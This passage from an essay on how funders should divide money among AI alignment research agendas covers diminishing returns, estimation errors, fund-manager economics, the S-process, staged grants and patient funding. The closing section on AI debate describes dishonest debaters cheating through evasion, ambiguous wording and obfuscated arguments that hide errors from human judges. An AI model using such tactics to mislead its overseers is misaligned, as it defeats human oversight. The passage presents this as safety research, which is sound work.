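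Counting unfilled posts helps estimate how fast returns fall. If teams have money for posts they cannot fill, more money will mostly raise salaries. In the running example, agenda A's teams have 30 funded posts that have been open for over six months, while agenda B's teams have four.

A funder can rank an agenda's proposals by expected value per dollar and see how quickly the scores drop near the funding cutoff. If the best rejected proposal is nearly as good as the worst funded one, the next dollar will do nearly as much good as the last. Reviewers' errors exaggerate the drop, so the funder should shrink the scores toward their average before measuring it.

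Agenda C has no previous funding increase to examine and only a few interested teams. Their budgets total $8 million, and they can't name anyone else they would hire this year with more money. The funder treats $8 million as C's absorptive capacity, which leaves room for $6 million on top of the $2 million from other funders. It uses β = 0.5 for all three agendas and keeps the logarithmic curve as a steeper alternative. Because teams in A are struggling to hire, A's returns are probably falling faster than either curve implies.

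## Splitting a budget between agendas

The invented funder now has an estimate of each agenda's promise, a curve for how returns fall, and figures for what other funders give. It should give each dollar to the agenda where that dollar will do the most good. Every grant lowers the marginal return of the agenda that receives it, so eventually a second agenda offers an equal marginal return, and the funder then gives to both. When the budget runs out, all the funded agendas have the same marginal return, which is higher than that of any unfunded agenda.

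On the logarithmic curve the marginal return is *p*/*x*, so the rule is to give in proportion to promise. On the power curve, *x* should be proportional to

*p*^(1/(1 − β))

which is the square of promise if β is 0.5 and the fifth power if β is 0.8. An agenda that is 20% more promising than another should therefore get 20% more money on the logarithmic curve, 44% more with β = 0.5, and about two and a half times as much with β = 0.8.

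### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose for now that the budget is $34 million, that no other funder supports these agendas, and that the funder has not yet marked A down for its unpublished attempts. The funder's estimates are then 1.2 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.0 for C. On the logarithmic curve, it should give $12 million each to A and B and $10 million to C.

A less careful funder uses the raw results without shrinkage, 2.0 for A and 1.4 for B. C has no result, so this funder assigns it the average of 1.0. This gives A too much money on every curve, but the size of the mistake varies. The table gives the loss as the share of the budget that a careful funder could throw away and still do as much good as the less careful one.

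| Curve | Best split (A, B, C) | Split from raw results | Loss from using raw results | Loss from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $12M, $12M, $10M | $15.5M, $10.8M, $7.7M | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| β = 0.5 | $12.6M, $12.6M, $8.8M | $19.5M, $9.6M, $4.9M | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| β = 0.8 | $14.2M, $14.2M, $5.7M | $28.3M, $4.8M, $0.9M | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The mistake costs about $0.8 million on the logarithmic curve and about $2.6 million with β = 0.8. The last column shows that a funder who ignored every result and gave each agenda the same amount would have done better on all three curves than one who trusted the raw results.

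For small errors, the share of the budget lost is roughly

*v* / (2(1 − β))

where *v* is the variance of the percentage errors across agendas, weighted by how much money each agenda gets. The logarithmic curve corresponds to β = 0. A higher β has two opposite effects. It makes the funder react more strongly to a difference between estimates, so a given error moves more money. It also means that returns fall more slowly, so each misplaced dollar does less harm. The first effect is larger, which is why precise estimates are worth more when returns fall slowly.

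Halving the errors cuts the loss by three-quarters, so the first improvements to a set of estimates help the most. Overestimating every agenda by the same percentage causes no loss, because the split doesn't change. A funder can therefore worry less about whether its scores are too high overall than about whether A's score is too high relative to the others.

This pattern does not hold if returns never fall. The careless funder would then put everything into A and lose nothing, because A happens to tie with B for first place. If A had really been worth 1.0, the same choice would have wasted a sixth of the budget.

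### How investors divide money between fund managers

Research has found that investors pour money into mutual funds that have just done well, and that those funds mostly go on to do no better than others. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) showed that this can happen even when managers are skilled and investors are perfectly rational. The pattern had seemed to mean that either managers had no skill or investors were foolish. In its simplest form, the model has four steps.

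1. A manager beats an index fund by α a year before costs, on average. In any one year the result is *R* = α + ε, where ε is luck. Investors don't know α, but they have an estimate of it, φ.

2. After each result they update the estimate:

   new φ = old φ + *w* · (*R* − old φ)

   This is the shrinkage formula applied to one result at a time. The weight *w* gets smaller as the manager's record gets longer.

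3. Costs rise with the size of the fund, *q*. A manager with more money has to place larger orders, which move prices, and has to use weaker ideas once the best ones are full. If the cost per dollar is *a* · *q* and the fee is *f*, investors expect to beat the index by

   φ − *a* · *q* − *f*

4. Investors add money while this is positive and withdraw it when it is negative. They stop when it reaches zero, at

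   *q* = (φ − *f*) / *a*

Suppose investors think a manager beats the index by 4% before costs and fees, the fee is 1%, and each extra $100 million raises costs by one percentage point. The fund will grow to $300 million, where costs are 3% and investors expect to match the index. Then the manager does 10 points better than expected in one year. Investors give that result a weight of 0.1 and raise their estimate to 5%, so money flows in until the fund reaches $400 million. Costs rise to 4%, and investors again expect only to match the index.

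The manager is probably better than investors first thought, but next year's investors won't benefit. The manager's skill shows up in the fund's size and in its annual fees, which have risen from $3 million to $4 million, so weak persistence in returns doesn't show that managers lack skill. Berk and Green fitted their model to data on flows and fund closures and estimated that about 80% of managers had enough skill to cover their fees.

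### Do real investors behave this way?

Real flows follow performance. Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, found that flows respond more strongly to recent results at young funds than at old ones, as they should if investors are learning. Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, found that the best performers attracted disproportionately large inflows, while investors were slow to leave the worst. They also found a stronger response to good results at funds that charged higher fees, and they took higher fees as a sign of heavier marketing. The four steps above would not produce this difference between funds, but it fits the effect of newspaper rankings that Kaniel and Parham later measured.

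Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, followed 1,892 US stock funds between 1962 and 1993. Differences in costs, and the tendency of stocks that have recently risen to keep rising, explained almost all of the persistence in the funds' returns. The main exception was that the worst funds continued to do badly. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, compared actual funds with simulated ones whose managers had no skill. They found few managers skilled enough to cover their costs, although the top funds showed some skill before costs. As a group, the funds trailed the market by about as much as they charged. In Berk and Green's model, investors stop adding money to a fund when they expect its return after costs to only match the market's, so real investors seem to leave too much money in these funds.

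The model also depends on returns falling as money arrives. Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, found strong evidence of this for the industry as a whole. When actively managed funds own more of the stock market, each fund has more trouble beating the market. Their evidence for single funds was weaker, because the estimates were no longer statistically significant after they corrected for bias. Zhu (2018) refined the method and found a significant effect at single funds, while Adams, Hayunga and Mansi (2022) disputed that size harms performance at all. Reuter and Zitzewitz compared funds near Morningstar's cutoffs and also found little effect of size.

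If the industry-level finding is right, crowding can reduce returns even when every fund stays small. The equivalent in alignment would be twenty small interpretability teams competing for the same few mentors and the same obvious experiments. A funder who checks only whether each grantee is growing too fast would miss this crowding.

### What carries over to philanthropy

The funder updates its view of an agenda by the same formula, so what was said about learning applies directly. The point about size applies too. If funders have been sensible, the best agendas are already large, and the next dollar given to them does only ordinary good. Disappointing results from A's latest expansion would therefore be weak evidence that A was a poor agenda. For the same reason, which agenda is best is a bad guide to where the next dollar should go.

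Donors fail to stop funding an agenda that has grown too large, because it keeps publishing papers and they see no poor returns that would prompt them to leave. Fund investors stay too long even though they receive a report of their returns every quarter, so we should expect donors to do worse.

Another difference is that a fund manager can charge a fee that keeps the fund from growing too large, while nobody charges donors a fee for crowding an agenda. Everyone who invests in a fund earns the same return, so money keeps arriving until the *average* dollar does no better than the index. If the manager who beats the index by 5% before costs charged no fee, the fund would grow to $500 million, where costs cancel the entire gain and nobody benefits from the manager's skill. At $250 million, it would have beaten the index by $6.25 million a year after costs. Managers have good reason to charge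 a fee that keeps the fund smaller, because the fee is how they are paid for their skill. A donor who thinks an agenda deserves more because it has achieved a great deal per dollar is looking at the average and will push it past the best size.

In *The Mismatch Between Mutual Fund Scale and Skill*, Song (2020) found that many investors credit managers for gains that came from their funds' investment style rather than their own skill. Funds that benefited grew too large for their managers' skill and later underperformed. Donors could easily make the same mistake in alignment, where results can improve because the AI models researchers work with have become more capable. A funder should therefore compare an agenda's recent results with those of other agendas in the same year, when everyone had access to the same models.

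### A few big bets or many small ones

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, argued in *Hits-based Giving* (2016) that a funder should accept a high rate of failure because a few enormous successes can account for most of the good it does. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. He was open to projects with more than a 90% chance of failing if success would be valuable enough. Readers often take this as an argument for a few large grants. Other funders prefer many small ones because they think nobody can tell in advance which will succeed.

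Alignment funders make both large single grants and many small ones. Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also funds biosecurity, had given $9.15 million across 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, according to Manifund. That averages about $7,200 per grant. The public platform grantmaking.ai split its $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants.

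Even when promise is heavy-tailed, concentrating the budget helps only if the funder has some evidence about which agendas are exceptional. Suppose a funder has $20 million and 20 agendas, of which 19 have a promise of 1 and one has a promise of 21, and β is 0.5. If the funder can't tell them apart, its estimate of each agenda's promise is 2. Giving each agenda $1 million produces a value of 40, more than half of it from the exceptional agenda. Putting all $20 million into one agenda chosen at random produces about 9 on average. If the funder has a test that identifies the exceptional agenda half the time, the best split puts 73% of the money into the agenda the test picks, and the expected value rises to 57.

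Concentrating the budget therefore depends on recognising the exceptional agenda, however much the best agendas outperform the rest. The evidence on reviewers is discouraging, since they are much better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. A funder with unusual access to a research team, or with a second independent result, may be able to judge an agenda better than a review panel can.

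The two camps also disagree, often without saying so, about how agendas fail. Suppose a safety problem only needs to be solved once, and an agenda given $10 million has a 10% chance of solving it. That chance rises with money along the power curve. A funder has $30 million to allocate among three such agendas.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $30M to one agenda | 17% | 24% | 30% |
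| $10M to each, chances independent | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| $10M to each, all succeed or all fail | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the agendas fail for unrelated reasons, splitting the budget is better unless β is above about 0.9. If they all rely on one assumption, for instance that models can't tell when researchers are testing them, they will all fail if it is false. Splitting the budget then doesn't reduce the risk, and the funder may as well pick the best team. Agendas with different names often share an assumption, so a funder should ask what single discovery would undermine several of them.

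Most of the exponents that Fortin and Currie measured for individual researchers were between 0.2 and 0.8. For global health, a comment on the forum post *against much financial risk tolerance* reports that Open Philanthropy studied GiveWell's top charities and found that each 10% increase in spending made the next dollar about 3.8% less effective. That implies an exponent β of about 0.62, at which an agenda 20% more promising than another should get about 60% more money. Returns may well fall faster in research, because charities that hand out malaria nets can repeat the same work in a new district. Either way, a moderate lead justifies a moderately larger grant. At β = 0.62, a funder would have to believe one agenda was about 2.4 times as promising as another to justify giving it ten times as much.

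A small donor can reasonably give everything to one agenda, because a small gift hardly changes the marginal return there. If a funder as large as Coefficient did the same, that return would fall substantially.

### Allowing for other funders' money

An agenda's returns depend on its total funding, whoever provides it. The hypothetical funder has $30 million, and other funders are giving $40 million to A, $10 million to B and $2 million to C. Its current estimates are 1.12 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.00 for C, with β = 0.5, and C can use at most $8 million. Applying the rule to each dollar in turn gives the order in which to fund the agendas.

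| The funder's own money | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| First $4.9M | C only |
| Next $2.6M | B and C together, until C reaches its limit |
| Remaining $22.5M | B only |

In total, C gets $6 million, B gets $24 million and A gets nothing. A donor with $4 million should give all of it to C. Agenda A would receive money only if the funder had more than about $42 million.

The split is more robust than the estimates behind it. It is the same with the logarithmic curve and with β = 0.8. A would receive funding only if its estimate were above 1.30, or above 1.24 with β = 0.8. A funder using the raw results would have moved $9.7 million from B to A and lost the equivalent of $2.6 million. The weakest point is B's growth from $10 million to $34 million in one year. B's teams submitted plans for $40 million, but plans for growth that fast are mostly guesses, and the funder has reasons to release the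 money gradually.

The calculation also takes the other funders' gifts as fixed, when in fact they may react. If the funder gives B $24 million, a donor who had planned to support B may decide that B no longer needs the help. Suppose other donors withdraw a share *d* of each dollar and spend it elsewhere. The dollar then achieves

(1 − *d*) · (marginal return in B) + *d* · (marginal return wherever the other donors' money goes)

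If other donors respond to the funder's dollar by moving 50 cents of their own to A, where the next dollar does about 14% less good, the funder's dollar still achieves 93% of what it would have if they hadn't moved their money. If they spend the 50 cents on something that does a tenth as much good, it achieves 55%. The loss from displacement is therefore small when the other donors have goals similar to the funder's, but large otherwise.

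Among other charities, crowding out can be large. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that a government grant reduced private donations by about 75% of its value, almost entirely because charities with a grant put less effort into raising money. An alignment funder could reduce this effect by asking grantees to keep their other applications going and asking other donors what they plan to do.

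An evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, is often happy for other donors to skip the organisations it fully funds, which lets them support good projects that it won't fund. The evaluator complained that colleagues paid too little attention to this, partly because the fund's software didn't highlight it.

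A matching pledge is meant to attract other donors' money rather than displace it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes pledges to match outside donations at rates such as 0.5, 1 or 3 times. These pledges made up $9.7 million of that year's $34.3 million total, and applicants who accepted them got a boost in the calculation because they would have to raise outside money. But a pledge brings in new money only if the outside donors would not have given anyway. If a one-for-one pledge of $100,000 attracts $100,000 and donors had already planned to give $80,000, it has added $20,000 in outside donations.

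Funders who act at the same time can also give an agenda more money than it can use. Suppose C has $2 million and can use $8 million. If three funders each give the missing $6 million without telling the others, C ends up with $20 million. This is most likely after a well-publicised result, because funders all read about it in the same week.

Shared mistakes are the other danger. If three funders of equal size make independent errors, the errors partly cancel in the combined split, and by the loss formula the loss is about a third of what one of them would cause alone. But the errors don't cancel if all three funders rely on the same inflated result. Funders can safely share budgets and plans early, but, like reviewers, they should decide on their own scores before comparing them.

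### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses software to apply the rule of equal marginal returns. In its S-process (S for "simulation"), each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, rather than proposing a grant size. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The simplest version needs only the value of the first dollar and the amount at which a further dollar would be worth nothing.

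Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar to project B at 10, and the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $20 million. For project C, the value starts at 8 and falls the same way to zero at $8 million. With $10 million to allocate, the software gives the first $4 million to B, which brings B's marginal value down to 8. It then funds both projects until the money runs out, leaving $8 million in B and $2 million in C, with the next dollar worth 6 in either.

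The funders draw the same kind of curve for the evaluators. A funder might value the first dollar spent on one evaluator's advice most highly, but prefer a second evaluator's top picks to the first one's twentieth pick. Each evaluator therefore describes what they would do with any budget and then competes for one, and the funders set the budgets only at the end. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this competition with the usual practice of leaving decisions to a foundation's staff.

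That can produce surprising totals. The table's 2026 estimates come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), and the 2026 results come from Manifund.

| | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track, six evaluators | $6–12M | $15.0M | $10–20M | $13.5M |
| Freedom Track, three evaluators | $2–4M | $14.0M | $2–4M | $31.2M |
| Fairness Track, three evaluators | $2–4M | $1.8M | $2–4M | $8.0M |
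| Average of all evaluators | – | $3.6M | – | $10.4M |

In 2026 the Freedom Track directed almost eight times the top of its estimate and about half of the round. This was probably because the two funders, Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz, wanted to keep following the track's three evaluators for much longer than the fund's organisers had expected. The increase doesn't show that projects about freedom had become more promising, because evaluators in every track could assess every eligible application. In 2025 the Freedom Track's evaluators directed $14.0 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million. As the designers intended, money followed the funders' curves instead of a quota, but this also made about half of a $63 million round depend on the judgement of three people.

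One enthusiastic evaluator can get a project funded even if the others think little of it. In 2025 the Freedom Track accounted for $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Main Track for the other $46,000. Someone who believes in heavy tails will like this system, because averaging a committee's scores tends to eliminate unusual projects. But it is also prone to the winner's curse. If twelve evaluators judge an ordinary project with independent errors, the most enthusiastic one's estimate will on average be 1.6 standard deviations too high. The fund partly offsets this with an artificial evaluator that averages everyone's curves and directed about a sixth of the money in 2026.

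If the curves are wrong, the allocation will be too. In the 2026 round, according to *SFF is very suboptimal*, one experienced evaluator's curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The evaluator changed some of them after a colleague objected. Another participant, who may have been that evaluator, replied that the figures had made more sense in context. Such a cap has the same effect as assuming that returns fall to zero at $1.7 million, and for large organisations it would affect the allocation more than any careful judgement about their promise.

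Evaluators also had little time. They were supposed to spend 30 hours and had to form opinions on at least 50 of about 200 applications, which allows at most 36 minutes each if they spend no time on discussion. Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports regularly spending more than that, sometimes several times more, and still feeling short of time. Zvi still viewed the process positively overall.

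Lightcone Commons applies the S-process to any number of funders. It grew out of funders' reluctance to go first, which displacement creates. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* says that the first investor gets the best price, whereas in nonprofit funding, "everyone wants to be last". If a donor waits, someone else may pay for C, leaving the donor free to fund a project that nobody else would support, but if everyone waits, C gets nothing.

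The platform splits a project's cost in proportion to how much each funder is giving away that round. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) describes one funder who would pay up to $100,000 for a project and another who would pay up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second pays the remaining $50,000 alone. If the first has a budget of $10 million and the second $5 million, they pay about $67,000 and $83,000 in total. Funders can see each other's planned allocations before committing and can change their own in response. The round closes only when everyone has approved the result. A funder who then fails to pay within two months can never take part again.

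This largely prevents three funders from each filling C without knowing about the others. It doesn't stop a funder from understating its interest in C in the hope that others will pay, though Zvi thinks anyone who tried would be easy to spot. It also doesn't make the evaluators' errors independent, since by default they can see one another's funding orders. Evaluators earn 2% of the money funders direct through them, which rewards being persuasive as well as being right.

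The curves also can't represent harm. An evaluator who expects a grant to do harm can value it at zero and argue against it, but Habryka gives neither funders nor evaluators a veto over other people's grants. For most alignment research, that is a reasonable tradeoff because it lets unusual projects through. But for work that might also make AI systems more dangerous, a single optimistic evaluator could be enough to get it funded, however much harm the others expected.

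## Staging grants and deciding when to move money

The hypothetical funder has settled on $24 million for agenda B and $6 million for agenda C, but it doesn't have to pay it all at once. C has no usable results, so the first money spent there will produce the first direct evidence of whether C works. If the funder pays in parts, it can use that evidence before spending the rest.

### Learning by trying

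Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with different average payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Playing the machine with the best record earns the most on the next turn, if the record is right. Playing a little-known machine usually earns less, but if that machine turns out to be better, the gambler can play it for the rest of the night. Trying new machines is therefore worth more early in the evening than late.

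William Thompson suggested the strategy now called Thompson sampling in 1933, with medical trials in mind. For each option, the experimenter draws one random value from the range consistent with the evidence so far. They choose the option with the highest draw, update the estimates with the result and draw again. The probability of choosing an option therefore equals the current probability that it is the best one.

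The funder's current estimates are 1.12 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.00 for C. If it drew once for each agenda, B would come out highest about 47% of the time, A 33% and C 20%. C has the lowest estimate but also the widest uncertainty, so it would still get one turn in five. (These figures concern promise alone and ignore what other funders give.)

Unlike a slot-machine player, who sees each payout before the next turn, an alignment funder may run two annual rounds before it learns anything solid from the first, because independent replications of alignment work take a year or more. If the funder expects only five more rounds, it will get to use what it learned in perhaps three of them.

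Unlike a slot machine, a research team also changes when it goes unused. If it misses a year's funding, it loses its staff, and someone has to recruit and train their replacements. Thompson sampling would leave B without money in more than half of all rounds, which few research groups could survive.

The funder's decisions also change the agendas it is choosing between. A large grant attracts students and other donors to an agenda, and it lowers the return on the next dollar. When a big funder withdraws, other donors may assume it judged the agenda unpromising and withdraw as well. The agenda's later results will then partly reflect the funder's decision as well as the agenda's promise.

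Money spent on a poorly understood agenda has some extra value because of what the funder learns, and the funder can calculate that value. This is the reasoning behind Thompson sampling, though a funder shouldn't use Thompson sampling itself to decide who gets paid.

### What three more studies are worth

Suppose the funder has a separate $20 million grant that must all go to one agenda. Before deciding, it could pay for three more independent studies of A. The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision, so the studies are worth nothing if the funder would make the same choice whatever the results. For round numbers, we ignore the discount for A's unpublished attempts, which puts A's estimate at 1.2, and treat the rival agenda's estimate as fixed.

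The first step is to work out how far the studies could move A's estimate. The prior counts as four results and A has one, so the remaining variance in A's promise is 0.36/5, or 0.072. With three more results it would be 0.36/8, or 0.045. The difference, 0.027, is the variance of the change in the estimate, so the standard deviation of the change is √0.027, or about 0.16. The estimate is as likely to fall as to rise.

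Now suppose the rival also stands at 1.2. Without the studies, the funder expects 1.2 whichever it picks. With them, it can choose A if A's estimate has risen and the rival if it has fallen, so it gains from good news and loses nothing from bad. For a bell curve, the average gain is 0.40 standard deviations:

0.40 × 0.164 = 0.066

This is 5.5% of 1.2. If every dollar of the grant is equally useful, 5.5% of $20 million is about $1.1 million.

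If the rival stands at 1.0, the funder would choose A anyway. The studies matter only if they pull A's estimate down by more than 0.2, which is 1.2 standard deviations and has an 11% chance of happening. The general formula for the average gain is

*s* · [φ(*z*) − *z* · (1 − Φ(*z*))]

where *s* is the standard deviation of the change, *z* is the gap between the two agendas divided by *s*, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area below *z*. With a gap of 0.2 the gain is 0.009, worth about $0.15 million.

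| Independent studies of A | Value if the rival stands at 1.2 | Value if the rival stands at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.73M | $0.02M |
| 2 | $0.95M | $0.09M |
| 3 | $1.09M | $0.15M |
| Unlimited | $1.78M | $0.59M |

When two agendas are nearly tied, the first study provides two-thirds of the value of three. When one agenda is clearly ahead, a single study is almost worthless because hardly any result could overturn the lead. If A were marked down to 1.12 against B's 1.20, three studies would be worth about $0.55 million.

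The funder then has to subtract the costs of the studies and of waiting for them. Suppose each study costs $100,000 and each month of waiting makes the grant 0.5% less useful, a loss of $100,000. If the rival is at 1.2, the studies are worth $0.79 million after paying for them, which justifies waiting up to eight months. If the rival is at 1.0, the studies cost twice what they are worth, even with no delay. The loss from waiting could easily be larger. If other funders' giving keeps growing at its recent rate, each month might reduce the grant's usefulness by closer to 2%. The longest worthwhile wait would then be about two months, and few teams could complete a study in that time.

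Starting the grant before the studies finish avoids the wait. If B would spend the $20 million evenly over four years, the funder can pay for the first year now, run the studies of A in the meantime, and then decide about the remaining $15 million. The information is then worth three-quarters as much, or $0.82 million, which leaves $0.52 million after paying for the studies.

That calculation assumes the funder can move the $15 million from B to A at no cost. If a fifth of the money would be lost to notice pay, recruitment and lost months, A has to look 25% better than B to justify the move, so its estimate has to reach 1.5. Three studies are very unlikely to raise it that far, and the value of running them drops from $0.82 million to about $20,000. Holding money back is therefore most useful when the money would pay for growth, because declining to create a new post costs less than ending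 an existing one.

### Resolution's conditional $52 million

A staged grant is paid in parts, and the later parts depend on stated conditions. Coefficient Giving's $160 million award to Resolution has a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for Resolution to give to other groups. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution was about a month old when it announced the award, and Coefficient was its only funder. The announcement came in the week of 10 July, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

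The conditions are tied to growth, not research results. If Resolution proved nothing in its first two years but hired well and needed the computers, it could apparently still receive the full amount.

There is a good case for making further funding depend on hiring rather than early results. Resolution's launch post describes its research as a set of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail", and gives no single bet a high chance of success. Some of the theory will take years, so a condition on early results would push researchers towards whatever they could finish and publicise before the deadline. Hiring is easy to check and bears directly on whether more money would be useful. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, and says a shortage of experienced researchers is one of the bottlenecks in spending alignment money. If it can't find them, the extra $52 million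 would achieve little.

Conditions on growth don't protect the funder from paying for an agenda that has failed, and an organisation can meet a hiring target with weaker people or with people from other alignment groups. Resolution acknowledges that it may make the shortage worse. It has also added a team working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* says this research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, the scenario Resolution gives as its reason for hurrying. These researchers would count the same as any others towards a simple headcount target.

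Coefficient has in practice left Geoffrey Irving much of the decision about moving money between agendas. Resolution covers several agendas, from scalable oversight to game theory, and gives wide freedom to its research directors, who all report to Irving. A larger test of the research may come when Resolution raises money again. It planned to ask for at least ten times its original target of $100 million to $150 million if it could show that many lines of research were going well. Before then, Coefficient could ask for something that doesn't depend on success, such as a yearly account of which lines of research Resolution has dropped and why.

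### Small first grants and paid replications

Most funders start smaller. Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became the MATS fellowship, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025). The Alignment Research Center, a theory group, received $265,000 in March 2022 and a two-year grant of $1.25 million eight months later, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. This works like a staged grant, except that the funder never promised the second part. Grants from the UK's Alignment Project are usually between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI.

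The money for Resolution would cover about 600 grants the size of the Alignment Research Center's first. A funder that made 600 such grants would learn about many more people and ideas, and could stop any grant without losing much money. But it would need far more staff time and would learn little about what a large team can do. Small grants also produce nothing in an agenda with a high minimum cost. As with Timaeus, we can't tell from the success of MATS and the Alignment Research Center how many similar grants failed.

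Replications are another inexpensive way to get information, and they suit agendas with one striking result better than a bigger grant to the original team. The arithmetic above suggests replicating a result that a close upcoming decision depends on. The funder should work out and write down in advance what each outcome would mean, so that a poor result is harder to explain away. In the $20 million example, A ends up ahead of a rival at 1.2 only if the three new studies average more than 6 out of 10, and falls behind a rival at 1.0 only if they average less than about 3.3.

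A replication team that hopes for later grants from the same funder may prefer to confirm a famous finding, so the contract should guarantee the full fee and require publication whatever the result. The funder can also pay the original authors to spend a few days answering questions, which prevents some arguments over whether the replication team did the experiment properly.

### How long to wait before judging

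In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third because they thought it almost certain to fail. The third project was a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put nearly all the money into it, and it worked within four years. The reviewers of the renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn’t follow our advice." In 2007 Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

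One story proves little, but *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) uses it to introduce a systematic comparison between the NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity. The institute is much more patient with the biologists it funds than the NIH is.

| | Howard Hughes investigators | Standard NIH grants |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three years |
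| First review | Lenient | Like any other |
| If not renewed | Two more years of reduced support | Money stops |
| What the money is for | A person, who can change direction | A specified project |
| Feedback | Detailed, from eminent scientists | Limited |

Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared these scientists with 393 NIH-funded biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to biologists whose records resembled those of the appointed scientists. They also compared each scientist's output before and after the appointment. By their preferred estimate, the appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the top 1% for citations by 97%.

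The investigators also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. That fits the idea that patient funding led them to take risks, and it is harder to explain if the institute had merely picked rising stars.

The two groups' output was about the same for three years after the appointment, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four to five years. A funder that had set its review for year three would have seen no benefit and might have closed the programme.

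The institute ended 15.5% of appointments at the end of the first term, and a scientist's output in that term had no measurable effect on who stayed. At the end of the second term it ended 28% of the remaining appointments, and output then strongly affected who stayed. About six in ten scientists passed both reviews. Economic theory supports waiting to judge output. In a model by Manso, people explore new methods only if early failure is safe and later success is rewarded, so the funder does best by promising not to act on poor early results, even when acting on them would look sensible at the time. This conflicts with the value-of-information calculation, which treats researchers' choices as fixed and therefore counts any early evidence as useful. A funder can follow both by promising not to judge results for a set period and judging them strictly afterwards.

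Howard Hughes investigators had more money than the scientists they were compared with, and published no more per dollar. The study can't rule out that the institute's judges were good at spotting scientists who were about to branch out. It covers only exceptional researchers, and the institute's reviews took a lot of time from eminent scientists, which alignment funders don't have access to. Some funders also expect AI to transform society in five years, as long as the institute's grants lasted. But machine learning experiments take less time than work with mice, so a funder can wait only as long as results in the field normally take.

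### What pension plans lost by switching

Pension plans hire outside firms to invest their money, and replace them when results disappoint. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) covers these decisions at 3,400 American plans and similar institutions between 1994 and 2003. The plans hired firms after large excess returns (returns above the firms' benchmarks) but got no excess returns from them afterwards. According to figures LeCompte gives from a 2006 draft, managers of American shares had an excess return of 12.0% before hiring and 0.7% after.

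The fired managers and their replacements both roughly matched their benchmarks for two years, but by the third year the fired managers had pulled ahead, Institutional Investor reports. Wahal told AZ Big Media that plans would have earned more by keeping the managers they had, even before counting the costs of switching. Institutional Investor also describes a separate analysis by Stewart's group, which found that the previous year's best performers took in almost twice as much new money as the worst performers, then did worse than them by 3.2 percentage points the next year. The group estimated the total loss from such moves at $20 billion a year.

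A follow-up, *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2020), covers $1.6 trillion of hiring decisions between 2002 and 2017. It reported that the firms that plans hired went on to earn significantly less than those they passed over. The published version (Goyal and colleagues, 2024) emphasises personal connections between plans and firms, which affected hiring about as much as past performance did and brought no better returns.

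The winner's curse explains much of this pattern, since plans hired managers after lucky runs and fired others after unlucky ones. As with mutual funds, the results don't show that managers lack skill. They also don't show that switching is always a mistake, since the plans chose when to switch largely by looking at recent returns. An alignment funder that moves money after one bad year would be using the same rule with noisier data. Switching would also do more harm, because a small research team often has no other funder, while a fired investment firm usually has other clients.

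### AI debate after its 2020 setback

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, in which two models break a hard question into smaller ones until they reach one that a human judge can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a long change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to which version of a code library is installed, and the judge can look that up without reading the rest. The 2018 paper proved that a judge with limited time could in principle decide very hard problems this way if the debaters had unlimited computing power.

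In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people debated physics questions before human judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to cheat, such as evasion and ambiguous wording, and changed the rules to prevent them. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater builds a long argument containing an error that neither side can find.

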